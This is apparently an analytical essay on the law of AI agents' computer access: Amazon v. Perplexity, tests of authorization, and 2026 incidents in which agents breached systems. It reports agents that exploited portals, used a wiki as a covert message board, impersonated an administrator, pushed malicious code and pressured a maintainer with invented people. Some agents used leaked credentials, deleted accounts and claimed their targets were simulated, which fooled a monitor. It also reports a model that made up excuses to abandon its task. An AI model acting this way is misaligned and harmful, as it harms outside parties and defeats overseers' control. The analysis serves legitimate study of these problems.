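The error rate in the calculation is the share of resources meant to be closed that are actually open, and a ranking of this kind cannot supply it. Even an exact figure for the share of applications with at least one such flaw would not be enough, because it would count an application with one exposed record and a million well-protected ones the same as an application that exposes everything.

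Counts of exposed storage or leaked passwords show how many mistakes someone found, but not how many resources owners closed successfully, because a scan from outside mostly misses those. A scan also does not always distinguish a folder left open by accident from one published on purpose. For leaked passwords the count hardly matters, because a password that turns up in a public place was almost never meant for whoever finds it.

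The Nova Scotia figures are more useful because they directly give the share of open documents that were meant for the public, which is what Bayes' rule would be used to estimate. About 250 of some 7,000 open documents on the province's server were private, so about 96% were meant for the public. Calculating the province's error rate would also require the number of private documents it had kept closed. On AT&T's site, the share of open pages meant for the public was close to zero, since each page was meant for one customer but a stranger could open them all. Both sites had numbered addresses and didn't check who was asking, so an average across the whole web would have been a poor guide to either.

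An organization can estimate directly, without Bayes' rule, the probability that an open folder on its own systems was meant to be open to an agent. It can take a sample of the folders that the agent's login opens and ask the people responsible for them which ones they meant the agent to have. They could then close the others.

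## Amazon v. Perplexity and whose permission an AI agent needs

Unlike a page left open by mistake, the customer login that a shopping agent uses is meant to work. The customer has deliberately let the agent use it, but the store may not want the agent there. Does the agent need permission from the customer, the store or both?

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over this in court since November 2025. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity in August 2026, holding that it had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. The court therefore did not decide whose permission Perplexity would have needed, or whether the customer's would have been enough.

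### How the Comet Assistant shops

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can carry out tasks such as finding a toaster on Amazon and buying it. According to the court's description, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the Assistant follows them in the browser.

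On this account, Amazon's servers receive requests only from the customer's computer. EFF, Mozilla and three other groups told the court in a brief that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges thought this matched how both companies described the systems. Amazon drew a different conclusion from that description. It argued in a December 2025 filing, summarized in MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, even if it works through the user's computer.

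The companies also disagreed about whether the agent had to identify itself. A browser normally sends each site a short text called a user-agent string, which names the software. Amazon wanted Comet's string to show when a user had turned on the agent. Perplexity refused, and Amazon says Comet passed itself off as Google Chrome.

A site usually has to trust the user-agent string it receives, as AT&T's servers did when Spitler's browser claimed to be an iPad. Still, if Perplexity's agent had identified itself accurately, Amazon could easily have blocked it. A duty to identify agents therefore lets a store exclude them in practice, unless another rule limits the store's reasons for doing so. This may be why Perplexity resisted identifying its agent, even though the request sounds modest.

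### Amazon's objections and its block

The two companies had clashed a year before the lawsuit. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive, Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. It agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies had settled on terms. Because Perplexity held those accounts, it would have been hard to claim that only its customers were using them.

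Amazon noticed Comet's agent in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the complaint's version of what followed. Perplexity's chief business officer denied that Comet was "agentic", though Perplexity advertised it that way. On August 19 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep the agent out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent Kaba's letter on October 31 and sued in November.

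Kaba's letter gives two main reasons for the objection. The first is security. Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect passwords, payment details and shopping histories, and outside researchers had reported that attackers could trick Comet into giving up a user's data. The second is that the agent makes shopping worse, since it may miss the best price and does not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. The security objection is much stronger, because a hijacked agent could harm Amazon as well as the customer, while a customer who pays too much because of a bad agent can stop using it.

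Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake, because an agent does not look at advertisements. It earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*. Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competitor. Wu adds that Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other companies' sites for Amazon's customers. None of this settles whether Amazon may refuse an agent, because under *Power Ventures* an owner does not need a good reason to refuse access.

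### The injunction of March 2026

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures*, which requires permission from both the user and the site once the site has objected. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained.

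The order never took effect. Chesney suspended it for a week to let Perplexity appeal, and the Ninth Circuit paused it on the day that suspension ended, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

McCarthy, in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, criticizes Chesney for not asking whether an AI agent is more like a browser or more like a human assistant using a borrowed login. He thinks the comparison with *Power Ventures* is imperfect because Power copied Facebook users' information into a competing service and used their contacts to advertise itself, whereas a Comet user is just shopping. That difference is important, but the rule Chesney applied depended on Facebook having told Power to leave, not on what Power did with the data. Amazon had told Perplexity to leave several times.

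### Who accessed Amazon's computers

On August 4, 2026, a three-judge panel vacated the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and Smith read this as referring to a person. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He then applied *Van Buren*, under which access means entering a system or part of one. He reasoned that the customer enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, which do not by themselves amount to entry.

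*Power Ventures* did not require a different result, because that court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had mostly analyzed authorization. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed too. That law also covers someone who *causes* access, but the panel thought that person was again the customer.

The point about tools shows only that the Assistant cannot violate the statute. But Amazon was suing Perplexity, and a company counts as a person under the definition Smith cited. The result must therefore depend on the second step, that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's system.

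Who accesses a server can't depend only on which machine sends the requests. If a hacker takes control of a stranger's laptop and uses it to get into a bank's server, the bank receives requests only from the laptop, but the hacker has surely accessed the server. Comet's users differ from the stranger because they chose the tool and told it what to do. The court mentioned both the users' instructions and the route the requests take, but the instructions probably explain the result better. The court also noted that the Assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers, which is the fact that most helps Amazon.

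Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. He worried that, on Amazon's reading, customers might be guilty of conspiracy or aiding a crime for asking an agent to shop for them. This is a good reason for caution, since millions of people could commit those offenses without realizing it.

The ruling may expose customers in another way, however. If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, she is the one who needs authorization. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. A customer who breaks Amazon's terms is fairly safe, because *Power Ventures* held that this cannot by itself violate the CFAA. A customer who kept using the agent after Amazon closed her account would be at much greater risk. Wu found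 nothing in the record suggesting that Amazon had closed any Assistant user's account.

### What the court left undecided

In a footnote, the panel declined to decide the remaining elements of the CFAA claim, which ZwillGen notes include whether Perplexity acted without authorization and whether Amazon had shown the required $5,000 loss. The decision therefore does not support the idea that an agent has permission to go wherever a login works. If the panel had found that Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers, it would have had to decide whether *Power Ventures* made that access unauthorized, and Amazon would have had a strong argument that it did.

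The questions of crime, civil wrong and consent therefore have different answers. On the record before the court, Perplexity probably did not violate the CFAA. It may still have committed a tort or broken a contract, because the panel limited its holding to "access" under the computer-crime laws and expressly left tort claims open. Amazon had not agreed to the agent's visits and had repeatedly told Perplexity so.

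The panel added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. It also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers, a question that became important almost immediately.

### The amended complaint

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the decision, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left it in place on September 10.

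On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that Amazon now relies on contract law. The evening before the filing, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice saying that an unauthorized agent violates the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The notice addressed the customer, which was the method the Ninth Circuit had said was still available to Amazon.

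Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended complaint. According to Eslinger (2026), the judge indicated at a November 20 hearing that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. Such a claim would fit the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, a Perplexity employee who tries Comet on Amazon's site is a user, and a company can be responsible for what its employees do at work.

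On December 1, Eslinger (2026) reported that the judge had trimmed the complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The most likely explanation for the difference is technical. The Ninth Circuit's decision concerned a browser that sends its own requests from the user's machine. If the iPhone and iPad versions work through Perplexity's servers, that reasoning does not protect Perplexity. This would also explain Amazon's accusation about the servers. This is an inference, and the judge may have had another reason. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Amazon still has to prove them.

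### The platform's veto

The Ninth Circuit did not reach authorization, so several answers are still possible on whose permission an agent needs. Chesney's answer gives the platform a veto. The customer may let the agent use her account, but the agent's provider lacks authorization once the store has told it to stay out.

The argument for giving the store a veto is that it runs the computers and has to deal with fraud and hijacked agents. It may have no contract with the agent's provider, and its technical blocks may not last long, since Perplexity got past one within a day. If the store can act only against its customers, it may have to close the account of someone who has done nothing worse than use a bad tool.

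But the veto turns a commercial disagreement into a possible federal crime. A store could use it against an insecure agent or one that finds customers lower prices elsewhere, and the CFAA would treat both the same. McCarthy proposes that courts distinguish malicious automation from software that discloses itself and follows the user's directions. Comet would have had trouble qualifying as the latter in 2025 because it did not disclose its agent to Amazon.

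### Kerr's agency test

Kerr's answer comes from his 2016 work on shared passwords, where he argued that someone given an account holder's password is authorized only while acting as her agent. A friend is authorized when he logs in to pay her bill, but not when he returns the next day to read her messages out of curiosity. Kerr returned to the question in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), a week after the Ninth Circuit heard argument.

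On this test, Perplexity is authorized when Comet buys what a customer asked for. Amazon could still withdraw the customer's account, which would also end the agent's permission. But if Amazon left her account open, it could not make helping her use it a form of hacking.

Kerr also questions whether an account that a store uses only to keep track of its customers is a gate. If it is not, the pages behind it resemble the public profiles in *hiQ*, and there is no permission for the store to withdraw. His doubt has some merit, because anyone can open an Amazon account, so requiring one excludes almost nobody. The trial court in *Ryanair* nevertheless thought that a free account was enough to let an owner exclude a company by letter.

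Besides tracking its owner, though, an Amazon account holds her address, payment details and order history, and her password keeps strangers away from them. The login is clearly a gate for that information, but it exists largely to protect the customer, who has chosen to let the agent through. Kerr's question therefore strengthens his agency test, because a login that only tracks customers may not be a gate, and the customer's approval should carry a lot of weight when the login protects her information.

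### Wu's presumption

Wu's presumption also starts from the user's permission, which passes to the provider while its agent carries out the user's task. To rebut the presumption, the store would have to show that a particular visit served the provider's own purposes.

The most relevant precedent is *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision. Rimini provided technical support to companies that had licensed Oracle's software. It used automated tools to download Oracle's support materials for those companies, which Oracle's terms of use prohibited. The court held that Rimini had not violated California's computer-crime law, because its clients were entitled to the materials and only the method of downloading broke the rules. Wu sees Amazon's objection to Comet the same way, because the customer may enter her account and Amazon objects only to the software she uses.

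*Oracle* supports Wu's position but does not settle the matter. The court applied the California statute, not the CFAA, and distinguished *Power Ventures*, so both decisions remain good law. Oracle's prohibition was also a general rule about method in its terms of use, whereas Amazon specifically told Perplexity to stop.

Perplexity's new version is harder for Wu to explain, because it got past a technical barrier Amazon had built to stop the agent. Wu answers that the barrier checked what software the customer was using, while her password remained valid. He calls this kind of barrier a terms-of-service limit "dressed in code". Kerr's 2016 theory supports this answer, but his 2003 test might not, because Perplexity circumvented a restriction Amazon had written in code.

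Wu's exception applies when the provider uses the customer's session for more than the customer's immediate request. For example, it would apply if an agent bought a toaster for a customer and also copied the customer's order history into the provider's advertising database. Wu thinks Perplexity has not done anything like this, since Chesney herself found that Comet sent data to Perplexity's servers to carry out users' tasks.

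The exception may be hard to enforce. Wu points out that the store can examine the agent's requests when they reach its servers. But if the provider takes a screenshot to complete a purchase and later reuses it to train a model, the store sees only an ordinary visit. It would have to sue to find out what happened to the screenshot.

Wu draws support from wiretapping cases in California, where some courts treat a vendor that records a conversation for one party as an extension of that party if the vendor does not use the recording for its own purposes. Other courts ask whether the vendor is capable of doing so. A similar capability test for agents would weaken the case of Perplexity, whose terms reserve broad rights over customers' data.

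### An agent on the provider's own servers

Many agents do not run on the user's computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, runs on its own virtual computer. If a customer asks such an agent to buy the same toaster, the requests reach Amazon from the provider's machines.

Cooley warns that agents carry greater legal risk if they do not relay their actions through the user's computer. This difference could matter a great deal under the Ninth Circuit's approach, though it would be odd if it alone made the provider a criminal, since the customer has asked for the same thing and let the agent use the same account either way. The table compares the approaches, assuming that the customer has asked for the purchase, that the purchase requires a login and that the store has told the provider to stay out. In the last column, the provider also copies the customer's order history for its own product.

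| Approach | Agent on the customer's computer | Agent on the provider's servers | Provider also copies data for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's veto | Unauthorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized |
| Ninth Circuit's access test | Provider probably does not access the store | Undecided; if the provider does access it, *Power Ventures* may apply | Depends on how far the provider controls the agent |
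| Kerr's agency test | Authorized | Authorized | Copying unauthorized |
| Wu's presumption | Presumed authorized | Presumed authorized | Presumption lost for the copying |

An advantage of Kerr's and Wu's tests is that moving the software to another machine does not change the result. The two tests can give different results when an agent strays from its task without benefiting its provider, as when the sales agent opens the personnel folder. Wu's presumption still covers that access, but it may be unauthorized under Kerr's test.

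For a criminal statute, either of these tests seems better than a veto, but neither shows that the store has consented. A developer who knows that a store has refused its agent can reasonably argue that the refusal should not make the agent's access a crime, but cannot claim to have the store's permission. If the developer disguises the agent, it is hard to argue even that the store tolerated it.

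### Intent when no person chose the step

Besides doing what its user asked, an agent can take a step that no person chose. The program cannot supply the intent that the CFAA requires. Wu quotes the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who write that AI systems "do not have intentions in the way that humans do", and concludes that the intent must be a human principal's.

This works well for the toaster, because the customer intended the purchase, but less well for the manager whose agent opens the personnel folder. She intended to get a sales summary and may not have known the folder existed. If careless access does not count as intentional, she has probably committed no crime, and neither has the company that made the agent. A human assistant who knowingly opened a folder closed to him might have committed one. The agent can therefore read files nobody allowed it to read without anyone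 breaking this law.

People can still be liable when they leave the details to software. Robert Morris did not choose each computer that his worm entered, but he wrote it to guess passwords, so he intended that kind of entry. Someone who tells an agent to get a rival's customer list by any means is in a similar position. People at Perplexity also chose to release a version of Comet that got past Amazon's barrier, though whether that release led to unauthorized access depends on the arguments about gates and vetoes.

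The difficult case is a deployer who knows that an agent sometimes goes beyond its task and runs it anyway. If she knows the agent is practically certain to break into something, a court could probably infer intent. A one-in-a-hundred risk on each run looks more like carelessness, even if she runs the agent a thousand times and can expect about ten intrusions.

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, concerns the prosecution of unlawful access through AI agents. An executive order can direct prosecutors to pursue certain cases, but it cannot remove the intent requirement or settle what "authorization" means, because only Congress can change the statute.

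A civil suit under the CFAA has the same difficulty, but other civil claims, such as negligence, do not require intent. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should hold the people and companies that use AI programs to objective standards of conduct. Such a standard suits the personnel folder case better than a test of intent, because an employee whose file the agent read could argue that the company was careless to give the agent that login, without having to prove that anyone meant the agent to open the folder.

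## What AI agents have done when nothing stopped them

Several times in 2026, AI agents got into computer systems that nobody had sent them to. These incidents are evidence of how agents treat unguarded paths only if the paths were unguarded. An agent that exploits a flaw to get past a control has shown that it will defeat an obstacle, but not how it treats an unprotected folder. News reports often treat both as the same problem, so each incident needs to be checked for any control that the agent got past.

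### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending reached non-public files on a website for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on September 10.

OpenAI's first account, an email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, reported that the model had used a security vulnerability. The agency's own testers confirmed it five days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the email as also saying that the model had not needed a "private account or password", which could suggest that the files were openly accessible. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said blocks on the site had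 been telling the agent "no". His deputy, Richard Marles, said that the agent had chosen to "scale the fence".

At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). His description suggests that the files were protected, but weakly. Even under Kerr's code-based test, exploiting such a flaw would probably count as circumvention.

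The agent obtained only minor information, which OpenAI described as aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records. Marles said that the agents' contacts with three other Australian sites appeared normal. However, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five government sites, some of it non-public. None of these accounts quotes the agent's reasoning, so they do not show whether it understood the blocks as a prohibition or a technical fault to work around.

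### A wiki that anyone could edit

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, is a better example of an unguarded path because visitors can edit its pages, much as they can on Wikipedia. Agents made more than 15,000 edits there beginning in May, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged its agents had used wiki sites as message boards.

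The agents were doing web research. According to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, they had to find answers in several rounds, with far less time in the rounds after the first. They used the wiki to tell each other which questions might come next.

By custom, visitors who find an open edit button probably have permission to correct an article, but that permission is hard to extend to posting thousands of notes for other agents. Under *Lennon*, the quantity alone might exceed the license, since the site's administrator could not delete the posts as fast as the agents wrote them.

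The agents' response to the deletions is stronger evidence. When a moderator began removing pages in June, one agent noted that a cleanup was under way and told the others where to look if its page vanished. The researchers who found the activity say that some agents also posed as an administrator by using a username nearly identical to the administrator's. Even if an agent took the deletions for routine maintenance, that would not explain the impersonation. These agents had seen that someone was removing their posts and planned around it, so they had probably not mistaken silence for approval.

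OpenAI disputes that this was hacking. It is probably right about the ordinary edits, since the site accepted edits from everyone, but the researchers say that the agents also searched the site for weaknesses. Whether or not this was hacking, the site's operators had not agreed to let agents use it as a message board.

Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents searching the open web for exposed API keys, which are passcodes that let software into online accounts, and reusing them. This resembles the case of the password in a file. The evidence for the wider set of incidents is uneven. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but that much of it lacked independent confirmation and most of the new sites had no known link to any company.

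The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also reported on October 5 that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests, according to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026).

### Internet access for one purpose

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set its agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access so they could download the tools they needed. It had turned off the developers' filters against misuse, and it did not tell the agents to leave outside people and websites alone.

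AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The rate varied greatly by model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies that agents took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 with the other five models. These percentages are rough because the runs were not fully independent. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them.

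Like the valet's key, the internet access AISI gave the agents was meant for one purpose but worked for many others. AISI had not thought it clearly necessary to forbid deception, because the models had already had safety training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the task's scope. That mistake cannot explain all the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

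AISI describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agents thought their targets were real. When people publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It may have known that real people would stop what it was doing, or it may have been playing a role in what it thought was an exercise.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

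Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that Claude models had breached three organizations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left the models connected. The prompts did not limit where the models could look. Anthropic contrasts this "open path" with the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to escape an isolated test.

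The open path led only from the test to the internet. Some of the organizations' systems had weak passwords and others required none, so the models also broke through some real barriers. A model whose task is to break in will treat a password as part of the task, so the important question was whether it checked whose password it was.

The three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. In most of the other runs the model presumably had no open connection, so these figures don't give a failure rate. A later scan found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The problem is not limited to Claude, since OpenAI has disclosed a similar case, also in a test that Irregular ran. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model exploited a real website whose domain happened to match the name of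 the fictional target.

Anthropic first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said the models had arguably been reasonable to believe that everything was simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now thinks the models read the evidence selectively and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the same incidents, but until it reports, most of the evidence on the models' reasoning comes from the company that made them.

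### Treating reachable systems as part of the task

Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of an agent that treated being able to reach a system as permission to use it. When it could not solve its exercise, it looked for anything else belonging to the fictional target, whose name was nearly identical to a real company's. It then attacked the real company's website, downloaded user records and deleted an account.

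When Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at various points and asked, the model said the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorized to access the system 75% of the time. Its reason was that the website had the right name and was reachable from the exercise's network. When they asked who had granted the authorization, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. In replays of key moments, the model raised ownership or authorization in its reasoning without being asked only 1.5% of the time.

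The early version of Opus 4.6 acted much like the agent in the fifth test case. It got into an outside party's machine, found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access. It never questioned in its reasoning whether it was authorized, and whenever researchers asked, it said it was.

The researchers also replayed Opus 4.7's run with changes to the model's input and measured how often it then acted against the real website.

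| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the site or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made no clear difference, presumably because the model already thought so. The notice on the company's system greatly reduced the attacks, and most of what remained was reading, including of public pages that anyone may open. The operator's note stopped everything. (The percentages fit a sample of 48 replays for each condition. If that is the sample size, a true rate of up to about 6% could still produce a zero.)

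So Opus 4.7 usually respected limits that someone had stated, but did not look for unstated ones. This is encouraging for organizations that write clear rules, but less so when a personnel folder is left open by mistake, because an administrator who has forgotten the folder will not have put a notice on it.

### Claiming that the target is simulated

Claude Mythos 5 gave a different reason for going ahead. It published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet it could see was a simulation.

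The model interpreted this evidence poorly during the incident, clearly identifying only about 1% of the pieces as signs of the real internet. But when Anthropic showed the same pieces one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79% as pointing to real systems.

Correcting the model's belief that the target was simulated mostly did not stop the behavior, as it should have if that belief had been the cause. The researchers replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of them, much as before. Only telling the model outright that it was dealing with a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package that way, and even then it looked for a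 simulated place to upload it in 22% of replays. The model's talk of a simulation therefore looks at least partly like an excuse. Tests of its internal activity weakly support this reading, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive.

An unreleased research model seems to have been more sincerely mistaken. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a replica, and broke into outside systems. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. In July Anthropic saw this as encouraging, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, it always stopped. Unlike Mythos 5's behavior, this model's behavior seems to have depended largely on whether it believed its targets were real.

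When Mythos 5 was explicitly reminded that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time if it had taken one turn since, and 40% of the time after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The reminders came after a run had already gone wrong, so these results do not show how well a rule given at the start would hold. But an organization should not assume that an agent will keep following an instruction just because it obeyed at first.

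An agent's written reasoning can also mislead the people supervising it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to treat the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions, their results and the user's messages, the system flagged about 50%.

### Tests of newer models

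Anthropic then built two simulated scenarios to compare models from the beginning of a task. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lay outside the stated scope. Over 150 runs, Anthropic measured how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside party's system. In the other, the model could not finish an ordinary programming or data task without testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the isolated environment it worked in.

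| Claude model | Severely harmful action outside the task's scope | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first column is more relevant to unguarded paths, because the second is about breaking a barrier. The models rank differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it took severely harmful actions in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. A model's tendency to stay in scope therefore probably depends on the situation.

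The rates are less reliable than the contrast. An automated auditor was trying to make the models misbehave, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use. In every harmful run, the model also correctly thought the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking.

According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, went beyond its tasks less often than earlier models and never exceeded its authority in an internal test modeled on the Hugging Face incident. That test may not show much, because when Anthropic ran a simplified version of the same scenario, none of its production models carried out the attack, not even Mythos 5, which did badly on the other scenarios.

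In August, before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the development of its models and revising its rules for testing them. According to The Insider, the measures included a two-week pause and more use of other AI systems to monitor agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to be sure that more powerful models would behave predictably and stay under human control.

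### Too much caution

All of these experiments test whether agents go too far. A model that refused every task would have passed them, so low rates of misconduct do not show that a model can tell which actions are permitted.

Anthropic's automatic safeguards illustrate the opposite error. Its cyber classifiers, programs that detect possible hacking, flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three main transcripts, including many from before the model reached the internet, when it was still working inside the exercise. A single flag is enough to end a session, and the classifiers flag so much that Anthropic leaves them off in cybersecurity tests.

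The stricter safeguard would have stopped work that the model was supposed to do. A more permissive one, which Anthropic uses in its coding product, has instructions not to block intended capture-the-flag work. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that attack, though real, looked so much like a normal exercise.

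Models can also give up too easily. Anthropic's classifiers flagged about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes for biased reasoning, and in nearly a fifth of those, the model had made up an excuse to abandon its task. The model was not being too cautious about permission in these cases, and neither result measures how often an agent asks its user before opening a folder it was plainly allowed to open. A company would need to know that before telling its agents to ask more often.

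Some of the agents that went too far had first tried to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that it could no longer finish and tried to end the task. The command failed because of a mistake in the test's setup, and the model tried seven more times during the run. In another experiment, Anthropic told the research model that it could end its task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. When the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model discovered its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. When they started from a later point, with the model already exploring the internet and debating whether it was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.
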